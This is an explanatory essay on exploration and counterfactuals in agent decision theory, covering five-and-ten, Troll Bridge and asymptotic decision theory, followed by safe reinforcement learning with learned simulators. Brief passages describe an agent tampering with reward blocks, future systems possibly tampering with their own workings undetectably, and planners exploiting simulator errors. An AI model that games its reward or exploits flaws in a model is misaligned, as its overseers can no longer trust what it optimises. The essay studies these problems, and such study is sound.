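The inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so P(A = 5) is the same on exploring days as on other days. Taking the 10 therefore yields 0.005 more than taking the 5, whichever the agent usually takes. An agent that starts out taking the 5 learns this by exploring and switches to the 10. As the inductor updates on the new habit, P(A = 5) falls, and the agent's utility drops from about 0.105 to about 0.01. Exploring by taking the 5 now yields even less, so the agent has no reason to switch back.

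Exploring less often doesn't help, because the two utilities approach 0.105 and 0.01 as ε gets smaller. Simulated worlds don't help either, because if only the private bits change, P(A = 5) stays the same and the 10 still looks better.

Whether this is the wrong lesson depends on one's decision theory. A causal decision theorist would say the agent is right to take the 10, since taking the 5 doesn't cause the inductor to predict that choice. But a program that always takes the 5 earns about ten times as much, so a designer who cares only about utility would prefer that program.

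The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent is about as powerful as the agent, so it can predict the agent's habits but not when the agent will explore.

If the agent and its opponent both start out cooperating, the agent gets 5 instead of the usual 3 whenever it explores by defecting, so it learns to defect. The opponent gradually comes to expect this and defects too, and the agent's payoff falls to 1. When the agent explores by cooperating, it gets 0. If the opponent cooperates with probability q on a given day, the agent expects 1 + 4q from defecting and 3q from cooperating, so defecting is always better by 1 + q. In the long run q depends on the agent's habit, but it doesn't depend on the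 agent's choice on any one day, so the agent treats q as independent of its choices.

A predictor powerful enough to foresee exploration avoids this difficulty. If it supplies the prediction in the Newcomb-like problem, exploring by taking the 5 yields 0.105 and exploring by taking the 10 yields 0.01, so the agent learns to take the 5. But bits that others can predict aren't private. Privacy lets the agent separate the effect of an action from everything else that accompanies it, including what other reasoners would have expected of an agent that takes it. In these examples, those expectations account for most of the payoff.

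The agent could decide early in its computation whether to explore, while the predictor can still follow it. But later the agent would know that it isn't exploring, so it would give the untaken action a probability of 0, and that action's conditional expected utility would again be undefined. The agent could avoid this by ignoring everything it learned after the early stage, but it might then miss information it needs for the decision.

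### Matching pennies and the twins

In matching pennies, each of two players shows heads or tails, and the agent wins if they match. In Garrabrant's version, the agent plays against Omega, which can predict the agent's probability p of showing heads but not which side it will show. Omega shows heads if p is below 1/2 and tails otherwise. The agent therefore wins with probability p if p is below 1/2 and with probability 1 − p otherwise. It does best by setting p to 1/2, which wins half the time.

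Suppose the agent shows heads only when it explores, on 1% of rounds. Omega always shows heads, so the agent wins only when it shows heads. The agent concludes that heads is better and starts showing it on 99% of rounds. But then Omega always shows tails, so tails looks better. Either way, the agent wins only 1% of the time.

Simulating worlds with different bits leads to the same mistake, because the bits determine which side the agent shows but don't change p. Garrabrant explains that with private randomness, the agent's utility is linear in the choice it makes with that randomness, but not necessarily in the probability it sets.

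Gurkenglas, the commenter who had proposed an infinitesimal chance of exploring, suggested treating "show heads with probability p" as a separate action for each value of p. The agent can then find that 1/2 is best. Garrabrant agreed that this is how one wants to think about the game, but objected that Gurkenglas's agent assumes linearity rather than learning it from observation. To know where the assumption fails, the agent has to know how its own choice of p affects Omega's prediction.

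Garrabrant's twins each take a 5 or a 10, and both get nothing if their choices differ. They can get stuck on the 5 because each uses its own private random bits to decide when to try the 10. If they used the same bits, they would explore together, get 10 each and learn to take the 10.

Garrabrant used the twins to show that Gurkenglas's agent, which looks for a proof that its utility is a particular linear function of p, can also go wrong by proof. Here p is the probability of taking the 10. The agent disregards proofs about its own action, and Garrabrant assumes that it takes the 5 if it proves two different functions. The argument then goes as follows:

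- the twins have the same program, so the agent can prove that they make the same choice and that its utility is 5 + 5p;
- by Löb's theorem, it can also prove that its twin takes the 5, which makes its utility 5 − 5p;
- since it has proved two functions, it takes the 5;
- its twin does the same, so the proof about the twin was correct.

The agent protected itself against proofs of its own action, but a proof about its twin had the same effect. Gurkenglas replied that neither twin could prove what the other would do, because the other might explore.

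Garrabrant suggested two repairs. In the first, an agent that finds conflicting proofs takes an action for which the two functions give different values. The functions agree only when p is 0, so the agent would take the 10. This is very similar to the chicken rule, and Garrabrant thought that an agent with such a rule wouldn't need most of Gurkenglas's proposal. The second repair is to give the agent a proof system that can't prove what the agent will do, but he didn't know how to build one.

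### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, the payoff depends directly on whether the agent is exploring. *Musings on Exploration* describes a version in which the agent gets a utility of 0.5 for staying on its side of the bridge and 1 for crossing safely. But a troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent's exploration step is active, and the agent then gets 0 for crossing.

Suppose the agent first estimates that crossing is worth 0.3. It then crosses only when it explores, and the troll blows up the bridge each time, so the estimate falls towards 0. If the agent had started with an estimate of 0.8, it would have crossed by choice, received 1 and kept crossing. It can't discover that crossing by choice earns 1 by simulating worlds in which it explores, because the simulated troll blows up the bridge there too.

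*Troll Bridge* describes a version for an agent that reasons by proof. Crossing safely brings 10, staying brings 0, and crossing when the bridge blows up brings −10. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing brings 10 or 0, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the axioms of arithmetic that the agent uses are inconsistent. The agent can reason as follows:

- suppose I can prove that crossing brings −10, but I cross anyway;
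- I must also have proved that crossing brings 10 or 0, so my axioms contradict each other;
- the troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does bring −10.

If the agent can prove that crossing brings −10, then crossing does bring −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing brings −10, so it doesn't cross. As far as anyone knows, the axioms are consistent, so the bridge would have held. Inconsistency plays the role here that exploration plays in the other version, because this kind of agent can take an action it has proved to be worse only if its axioms are inconsistent.

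*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is an unfair test because a similar troll can defeat almost any method of exploration. If the agent explores at random, the troll blows up the bridge when the agent randomises. If the agent adds the value of information to an action's score, the troll blows up the bridge when that value is high enough to make the agent explore. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll blew up the bridge whenever they thought "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens." The essay argues that we shouldn't expect an agent to do well in an environment that punishes it for running randomised trials.

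The essay presented Thompson sampling as a possible exception. A commenter objected that it also randomises, by drawing a hypothesis at random. The author replied that the troll relies on the agent having two reasons to cross. A Thompson sampling agent always crosses for the same reason, that crossing is best under the hypothesis it has drawn. But the author then realised that the troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever crossing isn't the agent's highest-ranked action.

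Suppose a Thompson sampling agent assigns 90% probability to the hypothesis that crossing always yields 0 and 10% to the hypothesis that it always yields 1. About one time in ten, it samples the second hypothesis and crosses. The original troll finds no exploration step and leaves the bridge alone, so the agent gets 1 and learns to cross. The modified troll blows up the bridge because crossing has an expected utility of only 0.1, less than the 0.5 for staying. The agent then becomes certain that crossing always yields 0.

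*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* takes the problem more seriously, calling it "real and concerning". This conclusion is awkward because the essay also defends evidential decision theory, the approach that fails on the bridge. The essay argues that when an agent's estimate of what would happen if it took an action differs from its expectation conditional on taking that action, someone can offer it bets that together are sure to lose it money.

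The objection that the problem is unfair is strongest when the troll reacts to randomisation itself, because few environments punish an agent merely for experimenting. The objection is weaker against the version with proofs, in which the agent rejects the bridge before ever trying it. Milder forms of the first version are also realistic. The interviewer in the security guard example treats an occasional theft differently from a habit of stealing, even though the interviewer isn't trying to punish exploration.

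### Can a better theory do without exploration?

Some decision theorists regard forced exploration as a hack that a correct theory wouldn't need. An agent that is still deliberating doesn't know what it will do, because it might still find a good argument for any of its options. They think a theory should be able to compare actions using this uncertainty, without making the agent sometimes act at random.

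Almost every algorithm for bandit problems explores, because what the agent learns in one round can help it in later ones. In the five-and-ten problem, however, the agent may have only one decision to make and already know exactly what each bill is worth. Exploration then teaches it nothing about the bills and serves only to keep E[U | A = 10] well defined.

A better theory might therefore remove the need to explore only when the agent already knows what each action leads to.

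### Agents that predict themselves

Recent theories of embedded agency treat the agent's actions as part of what it has to predict. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe an agent that considers many possible "universes", each of which specifies both the agent's behaviour and the environment's. The agent evaluates an action by conditioning on taking it, as in evidential decision theory. Because this is undefined for actions with probability 0, they require a "grain of uncertainty": the agent must give every possible history a positive probability. Including one completely random universe is enough to satisfy this.

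This makes every conditional estimate well defined, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose the agent assigns 99.9% probability to universes in which it always takes the 5, and 0.1% to a universe where its actions and rewards are all random. When it considers taking the 10, it has to rule out every universe but the random one, so its estimate for the 10 is the average random reward, whatever the 10 would really bring. The agent resembles the one in *Embedded Agency* that could imagine going right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it.

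An estimate can also be unreliable when the action is merely unlikely. *Musings on Exploration* cites a theorem that the error in a conditional estimate grows as the condition becomes less likely. If the agent takes the 10 with probability 0.001, an error of 0.0001 in the probability of "X and A = 10" becomes an error of 0.1 in the probability of X given A = 10.

Meulemans and colleagues warn that self-prediction can make the problem of dogmatic priors worse. A self-predicting agent may take its own deviation from a policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe, so it may avoid deviating even if it doesn't believe that the environment will punish it.

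Suppose the agent gives a 98% probability to universes in which it never uses a certain command and earns 0.5 per step, 1.98% to universes in which it uses the command and earns 0, and 0.02% to universes in which it uses the command and earns 1. Given that it uses the command, the probability of a universe with no reward is 99%, so it values the command at 0.01 per step and never tries it. This can happen even if the command causes no harm, because the agent associates using it with being in a universe with no reward. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best response.

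Meulemans and colleagues say that finding a way to explore that safely overcomes dogmatic beliefs is a "critical open challenge". They leave this to future work for their own framework.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) studies a similar agent that uses a reflective oracle to predict its actions and observations together. The agent plans only one step ahead and predicts its later actions the way it predicts the rest of the world. It never gives any finite history a probability of 0, so it can't divide by zero, but Wyeth leaves open what happens when it learns to give some action a probability very close to 0.

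Such an agent can undervalue an action because it doesn't trust itself to follow through. In Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, the agent wants to get from one island to another and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink and drown. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that it will swim after jumping in, it values the jump at 0.4, so it stays and never learns that it would have swum.

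A designer could make the agent plan the whole sequence at once, so that it counts on itself to swim. But the agent could not then allow for outside interference with its actions. Wyeth gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation can flip bits in its memory. A robot that trusts its own plans completely would keep going back into the most radioactive room, expecting each time to behave properly.

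Wyeth tried to prove that the agent comes close to the best possible value if it is nearly certain it will keep choosing actions by its own rule. A later edit marks the theorem as broken because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

A more limited result covers agents whose actions sometimes go wrong by accident. If these accidents always have at least a fixed chance of producing each available action, the agent's estimates for all of the actions become accurate in the long run. Wyeth admits that this assumption builds in "a free exploration rate". If shutdown is one of the available actions, an accident will eventually shut the agent down.

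## Where would the simulated worlds come from?

To simulate taking another action, an agent needs a program that computes what the action leads to. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent has such a program because it knows what each bill is worth. The private-randomness proposal also assumes an accurate simulation. But suppose the agent has never used a certain command and has two models of its situation. In one, the command shuts the agent down and all reward stops, while in the other it makes the agent faster and the reward doubles. The models agree about everything the agent has observed so far, so the agent can't find out which is right by simulating them.

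The original difficulty, in Garrabrant's words, is that "untaken actions are not observable". Simulation shows the agent what a model implies about an untaken action, but not whether the model is correct. Either a designer supplies a correct model or the agent learns one from data. If the agent learns it, somebody has to collect the data, which may require taking the dangerous action.

### Choosing the most promising model

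In late 2016, researchers working on logical inductors developed asymptotic decision theory (ADT), in which the agent chooses among several candidate models. Each model is a function that accepts any policy and returns a utility between 0 and 1. The agent also has a list of policies, such as "always take the 5". On each round it does the following:

- for each model, find the policy on the list that earns the most in that model;
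- insert the agent itself into each model, and drop the model if the result differs too much from the utility the agent actually expects to receive;
- among the remaining models, choose the one whose best policy promises the most;
- follow that policy.

If π(M) is the best policy for model M, the agent picks the model with the highest value of

R(M) × E[M(π(M))].

The "reality filter" R(M) is 1 if the model's prediction for the agent equals the agent's expected utility, and falls to 0 as the difference reaches a tolerance δ, which shrinks over time. The agent learns its real utility after every round, so its expectations come to reflect what it has experienced.

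Suppose the agent has been taking the 5, for a utility of 0.5. In the first model, taking the 10 gives a utility of 1, and in the second it gives nothing. Both models correctly predict 0.5 for taking the 5, so both pass the filter. The highest utility available is 1 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, so the agent adopts the first and takes the 10. If it gets 1, it keeps taking the 10. If it gets nothing, the filter drops the first model for its wrong prediction, and the agent goes back to the 5.

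This agent doesn't need random exploration steps. In the market with the wealthy trader, nobody could settle a bet about the 10 until the agent took it. Here, running the first model can settle a bet about what it returns for the 10, so a trader can't distort that estimate forever.

ADT also handles the Newcomb-like problem in which an agent gets a larger payoff if a predictor expects it to take the 5. An exploring agent learns to take the 10 and loses that payoff. An ADT agent can insert the whole policy "always take the 5" into a model that includes the predictor. In that model, the policy earns about ten times as much as always taking the 10, so an agent that settles on the model adopts the policy.

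ADT does less well on counterfactual mugging, meaning problems like the coin toss in which the payoff after heads depends on what the agent would have done after tails. An ADT agent doesn't give anything up after tails. One commenter suggested that the agent use little computing power to choose a policy and much more to carry it out, so that it would commit itself before it could work out how the coin had landed. The commenter found this somewhat unsatisfying because no standard rule determines how much less power to use for the choice.

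### The button that always shocks

Although the agent never explores at random, it can still take an irreversible action if a false model makes that action look attractive. Suppose it earns 0.5 per round, and one model predicts a utility of 1 for the shutdown command while another predicts 0. Both have predicted its experience correctly so far. The agent adopts the first model and shuts itself down. A Bayes-optimal agent would first consider how probable each model is, but this rule assigns the models no probabilities. A far-fetched model therefore counts as much as a plausible one until the filter drops it, and the filter can't do that after a real shutdown.

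When mistakes aren't fatal, a finite list at least limits the number of false hopes. An infinite list removes this limit. Suppose that the agent can press a button that in fact always gives it an electric shock, and considers these models:

- the button gives a utility of 1 forever;
- it gives a shock the first time and a utility of 1 from then on;
- it gives a shock the first two times and a utility of 1 from then on, and so on for every number of shocks;
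- it always gives a shock.

After 100 shocks, the model that predicted exactly 100 has made no mistakes, and it predicts a reward of 1 for the next press. The agent therefore presses again, gets another shock and moves on to the next model, and this repeats forever. Cohen and colleagues use much the same imagined environments in their proof that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep pressing the red button.

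A commenter suggested borrowing from algorithms for bandits with infinitely many levers and penalising more complex models. For example, the agent might subtract 0.1 from a model's predicted reward for every bit needed to write down its number of shocks. If the agent can get 0.5 by leaving the button alone, it stops after about 32 shocks, because the next number takes more than five bits. But if the button would have started giving reward after 40 shocks, the agent never finds out. The penalty also does little about a button that kills the agent on the first press, since the model in which the button gives reward forever is among the simplest on the list.

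ADT also scores each choice separately, so even an agent with the correct model can ruin its future for a slightly better immediate result. A version for irreversible actions would have to evaluate sequences of choices, which the theory doesn't naturally do.

### The evil problem

The original paper on ADT claimed to prove that an agent that optimises for a given model will do at least as well in that model, on average in the long run, as any single policy on its list. A later analysis offered the "evil problem" as a counterexample. In this problem, a predictor works out which of two boxes this particular agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other one. One box is shiny, which is worth $10 to the agent, and the other is blank. Any two agents that take the same box get the same payoff, so the problem is fair by the paper's standard.

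Let p be the probability that the agent takes the shiny box. Always taking the blank box would earn $1,000 × p on average, and always taking the shiny box would earn $10 + $1,000 × (1 − p). If one policy earned more, the agent would move towards it, the predictor would move the money, and the other policy would start to look better. The agent settles where the two are equal, at p = 0.505. Each fixed policy would then earn $505 a round on average, but the agent never finds the $1,000 in the box it takes. It earns only the $10 that the shiny box itself is worth, and only when it takes that box, so it averages $5.05 a round.

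A commenter doubted that this refutes the paper. The original theorem describes what the agent does in the limit as one of its parameters, ε, goes to zero. There may be no program that computes this limit, in which case a computable model can't contain a predictor that copies the agent. The critic agreed that the evil problem doesn't work against the original version.

However, the critic had found a second counterexample. In it, the agent gets 1 if it makes the same move as an opponent who always uses the same probabilities as the agent. "Always left" and "always right" both earn 1. Because they are equally good, the agent in the paper mixes them half and half, and so does its opponent. They match only half the time, so the agent earns 0.5. The proof relied on the false assumption that if two policies earn the same, a mixture of them does too. The commenter accepted the counterexample and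 conceded the error, but pointed out that some other proof might still succeed.

### A game of chicken

The critic proposed a replacement theorem for "regret-free" models, in which an agent that optimises for the model expects to do at least as well as if it had optimised for any other. The critic conjectured that, if all the models are regret-free, an ADT agent will do as well in the long run as one that optimises for any model that keeps passing the filter. The follow-up, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), reports that the game of chicken is a counterexample to the conjecture in that form.

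In this game an agent drives towards an identical agent. It gets 0.8 if it swerves, 1 if it goes straight while the other swerves, and 0 if they crash. It has two models:

- in the copy model, both drivers follow whatever policy the agent inserts, so the best policy is to swerve with a probability of 90%, which earns 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81;
- in the delusion model, only the agent's own policy changes and the other driver carries on as before.

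Both models correctly describe what happens when the agent itself plays, so the filter can't separate them. If the agent always used the copy model, the other driver would swerve 90% of the time. The delusion model would then predict a value of 0.9 for going straight, and the agent would switch to it. If the agent always used the delusion model and went straight, so would the other driver. The agent ends up using the delusion model on 10% of rounds. The other driver then swerves 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and both models predict a value of 0.81.

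But the two drivers run the same program and choose the same model in each round. They crash on 10% of rounds, so the agent's average is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. An agent that always used the copy model would average 0.81.

*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* adds a second filter to deal with this. For each model, it compares the utility from inserting the model's best policy with the utility from inserting the agent itself, given that the agent chooses that model. The filter multiplies the difference by the probability of choosing the model, and drops the model if the result is above the tolerance. In the delusion model, inserting the policy of going straight gives a utility of 0.81. But if the agent chooses this model, the other driver does too, and they both get 0, so the result is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081. Without the multiplication, the filter would rely on conditional estimates for choices that the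 agent almost never makes, and a wealthy trader could again corrupt them.

With both filters, the agent's average loss per round, relative to an agent that optimises for the true model, goes to zero. The theorem requires a finite list of models that includes the true one. The true model must keep passing both filters, and the agent's expectations about its own utility and about that model's best policy must be right on average.

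This is hard to extend to a growing list of models. The tolerances would have to shrink faster as the agent added models, but if they shrank too fast, the true model might also fail the filter. According to the post, the largest obstacle is that nobody can guarantee the true model will pass. Even for a finite list, somebody has to supply a model that is already right about the untried action, and the agent may have to act on several wrong models before it settles on the right one.

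### A simulator built from recordings

Machine-learning researchers have tried to get around this by building the model from recordings. A learned simulator takes past observations and an action, and predicts what the agent will observe next. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use such a simulator to teach an agent which situations to avoid. Their method, ReQueST, starts with a model of the environment and then repeats three steps:

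- use the model to invent behaviour that would be informative for a person to judge;
- ask the person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral;
- train a reward model to predict these labels.

The method looks for four kinds of behaviour: those on which several reward models disagree, those unlike anything the person has labelled, and those with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. The high-reward examples can reveal mistakes before the agent acts on them. In a navigation task, an early reward model predicted higher rewards for moving further up and to the right, even beyond the goal. The method generated examples from the upper-right corner, and the person's labels corrected the error.

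In this task, Reddy and colleagues trained the reward model in an environment where the agent started far from a trap, then tested it with the agent starting near the trap. The model identified 100% of unsafe positions, and the agent never entered the trap. Two other methods, limited to queries about places the agent had visited, never learned about the trap, and their agents failed in 75% of tests.

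Reddy and colleagues wrote the simulator for the navigation task by hand. It added the agent's velocity and some random noise to its position. A program that knew the true rewards took the place of the person. The experiment shows that if the agent already has a correct model of movement, it doesn't have to enter a trap to learn that the trap is bad, but it doesn't test whether an agent can learn an accurate simulator.

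In a car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues learned the simulator from recordings of random driving. They acknowledge that collecting this data can lead to unsafe states, but argue that one simulator can serve many later tasks. If 100 unsafe events provide the data for 50 tasks, the average is two per task. This argument works for a car that leaves the road in a game, but not if the first unsafe event destroys the only agent, because there are then no later tasks. Reddy and colleagues also mention safe expert demonstrations and records of past failures as alternatives to random driving data.

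### Letting people explore first

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a simulator on safe demonstrations in a three-dimensional game. The agent had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off. Twenty contractors first spent a total of 160 hours on the platform, with instructions to explore it as thoroughly as possible without falling off. The simulator learned from their roughly 15,000 recordings to predict the view from the agent's position.

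Contractors then spent 10 hours judging simulated clips. They drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment, and set the curve to its lowest possible value whenever the agent came too close to the edge. In the real game, the agent simulated 128 random plans of 100 steps each, chose the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out the first 50 steps of that plan, and then planned again.

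A standard reinforcement learning agent, learning from its own experience, fell off more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to. Training with the simulator involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the contractors. The standard agent was better at the task, though, and collected all three apples, while the simulator-based agent usually collected two.

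Rahtz and colleagues also threw out every recording that contained an unsafe event, built a new simulator from the rest and collected new judgements. The resulting agent was about as safe as the earlier one, so it could learn to avoid the edge without any recording of a fall. Like a mentor, the people who made the judgements already knew what would happen, and the agent didn't have to find out by falling. Their judgements kept it away from places where the simulator had no data.

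This method needs situations that are nearly unsafe, such as standing close to an edge. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the cup is safe until the moment the robot opens its gripper. They suggest that the simulator might learn from recordings of plastic cups and generalise. A shutdown command is similar, because the agent is fully working until it sends the command. The agent also can't record what happens after it shuts down, so that data has to come from an outside observer.

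People must also be able to recognise the danger. Rahtz and colleagues think this is a reasonable assumption for present tasks, but expect that future systems might tamper with their own workings in ways people can't detect. They tested a simple kind of tampering by adding two blocks to the game and basing the agent's reward on the distance between them. The standard agent learned to push the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples. Only the agent trained with the simulator could do the task, though it still touched the blocks fairly often when the space was small.

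### Agents trained inside world models

More recent work uses the term "world model" for a learned simulator. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, a system whose policy learns by trial and error purely inside a world model built from a fixed set of recordings. The policy can therefore improve on the behaviour in the recordings without acting in the real environment. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, Dreamer 4 learned long sequences of behaviour in the game Minecraft this way. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) reports that agents trained only inside a world model also did well on game levels they had never seen.

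Both results show that an agent can practise in a simulation, but neither tests how to get data about irreversible harm. A player who dies in Minecraft can start again, so people lose little by recording fatal mistakes.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) build a simulator of a car-racing game from existing recordings. A person then drives in it for a few minutes and can do dangerous things, such as going onto the grass or, in a harder version, over potholes or into other cars. Afterwards somebody compares pairs of clips and says which is better and whether safety was the reason. The person's driving replaces ReQueST's repeated search for informative behaviour, which takes a lot of computing time.

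A reason can make a preference count for more. The reward model converts the difference d between the total predicted rewards of two clips into a probability that the person prefers the first:

P(first preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose an ordinary preference has a target of 0.75 and a preference based on safety has a target of 1. The rewards must differ by about 1.1 to meet the first target. No finite difference meets the second, so training keeps pushing the rewards for safe and unsafe driving further apart. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that giving safety as the reason for a preference can make the deployed agent much safer, though it sometimes worsens performance or other aspects of safety.

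The person can crash in the simulator without harming anyone, but the method assumes the original recordings already exist, so its training is only as safe as the driving that produced them. If the recordings contain no collisions, any collision in the simulator is a guess at what a real one looks like.

*SafeDojo* (2026) deliberately includes collisions in its training data. It trains a robot arm to follow instructions without hitting obstacles, using a world model that predicts video of what the arm will do. For each group of four tasks, the model and its safety components learn from 1,500 recordings, 750 of which contain a collision. All the collisions took place in a conventional physics simulator. To adapt the system to a real arm, the researchers used 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe data from the real robot.

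During training, the policy proposes 16 sequences of movements, and the world model predicts the result of each. One component estimates progress on the task, and another estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle. Training favours sequences with more progress and less risk than the others. It also raises the penalty for risk when the average predicted risk is above 0.2 and lowers it when the average is below 0.2.

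The policy completed tasks without a collision an average of 8.25 percentage points more often than the strongest alternative. When the researchers moved the obstacles to positions it hadn't trained on, it was only competitive with the best method that doesn't use a world model. It did best on average across five tasks with a real robot arm. The robot therefore didn't have to collide with anything to learn about collisions, but its designers already had a physics simulator that could model them. *SafeDojo* would have no source for the unsafe half of its data if nobody knew how to simulate an action's effects.

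### Errors in the model

A simulator that predicts single steps well can still go badly wrong over many. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of introducing a serious error, a 50-step plan has about a 61% chance of containing no serious errors, and a 100-step plan about 37%. An agent can limit the damage by replanning from real observations, as the apple-collecting agent did after every 50 steps, but this doesn't help if one of the first 50 steps is fatal.

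Rahtz and colleagues saw such errors in their simulator. Apples shimmered in and out of existence, and in some long simulations the scene dissolved into a jumble of colours. More data reduced the errors, but some remained even with 100,000 recordings. In principle, a designer could run an agent in the simulator to check that it is safe before releasing it, but Rahtz and colleagues say theirs was not accurate enough for this. They chose the settings of their reward models by testing the resulting agents in the actual game, which they acknowledge isn't an option in the real world.

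*SafeDojo* has the same difficulty, because its world model bases each prediction partly on its own earlier ones. During training, the researchers sometimes freeze the model's input images so that it learns to tolerate flawed input.

An agent that searches for the best plan also tends to find the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the simulator has a 1% chance of wrongly showing a harmful plan as excellent. The agent is unlikely to be misled if it examines one plan, but if it examines 128 and the errors are independent, there is about a 72% chance that at least one plan has such an error, in which case the agent will probably choose a plan that does. The same thing happens in ADT when the agent adopts whichever model predicts the best outcome. In both cases the agent favours overly optimistic predictions, which are most likely to go uncorrected where it has no data.

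*Physical AI* distinguishes two ways that errors in a model can affect an agent. If the agent uses the model to plan, an error affects the action it chooses now. If it trains a policy inside the model, the error becomes part of the policy and of its estimates of future reward. The survey says that imagined experience is limited by the model's accuracy and by what its data covers, and that researchers still need real or held-out data to evaluate the result. A policy may seem safe in the simulator because of the same model error that makes it dangerous in the real world.

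*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) warns that inaccurate models can lead to catastrophic failures. Its agent switches between planning with the model and following a learned policy directly. The agent did better than methods without such switching on several simulated control tasks where safety matters, but it still needs to have learned a safe policy to fall back on.

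### Exploring only where there is a way back

An agent can also use an imperfect model to decide which real experiments are safe. Before it tries something, it checks whether it could return to where it started, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's method. The model only has to be right about whether the agent can get back, not about what the agent will find. Each successful trip provides more data about which other places are safe to visit.

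The agent needs one plan for returning that works in all the models it takes seriously. Suppose a rover is deciding whether to enter a crater with two exits. It knows that one is firm and the other will collapse and bury it, but not which is which. Each of the two possible worlds has a safe way out, but if they are equally likely, any plan the rover makes has only a 50% chance of success. It should stay outside until it has learned more, perhaps by photographing the exits from the rim.

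The agent must also limit its total risk, not just the risk of each trip, because small risks add up, as they do in random exploration. To keep the total at 5%, it could track the risk it has taken over its whole life and stop exploring when it reaches that limit.

This rule excludes the shutdown command as long as the agent's model correctly shows that the agent can't restart itself. It also excludes harmless irreversible actions, such as striking the only match, and beneficial ones, such as going through the better of two doors that lock behind it. A designer could instead have the agent check whether it would keep access to good outcomes, but the agent would then need to know more about which outcomes are good and how to reach them.

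Rahtz and colleagues mention a related method that starts with a simple policy known to be safe and gradually allows the agent to do more. It guarantees that the agent will avoid a set of unsafe states, but the user has to specify these in advance. A person standing by to reset the agent would make some irreversible actions recoverable, and *Physical AI* lists affordable resets among the conditions for improving a policy through real interaction. An agent that has learned to count on resets will misjudge those actions when nobody is there to reset it.
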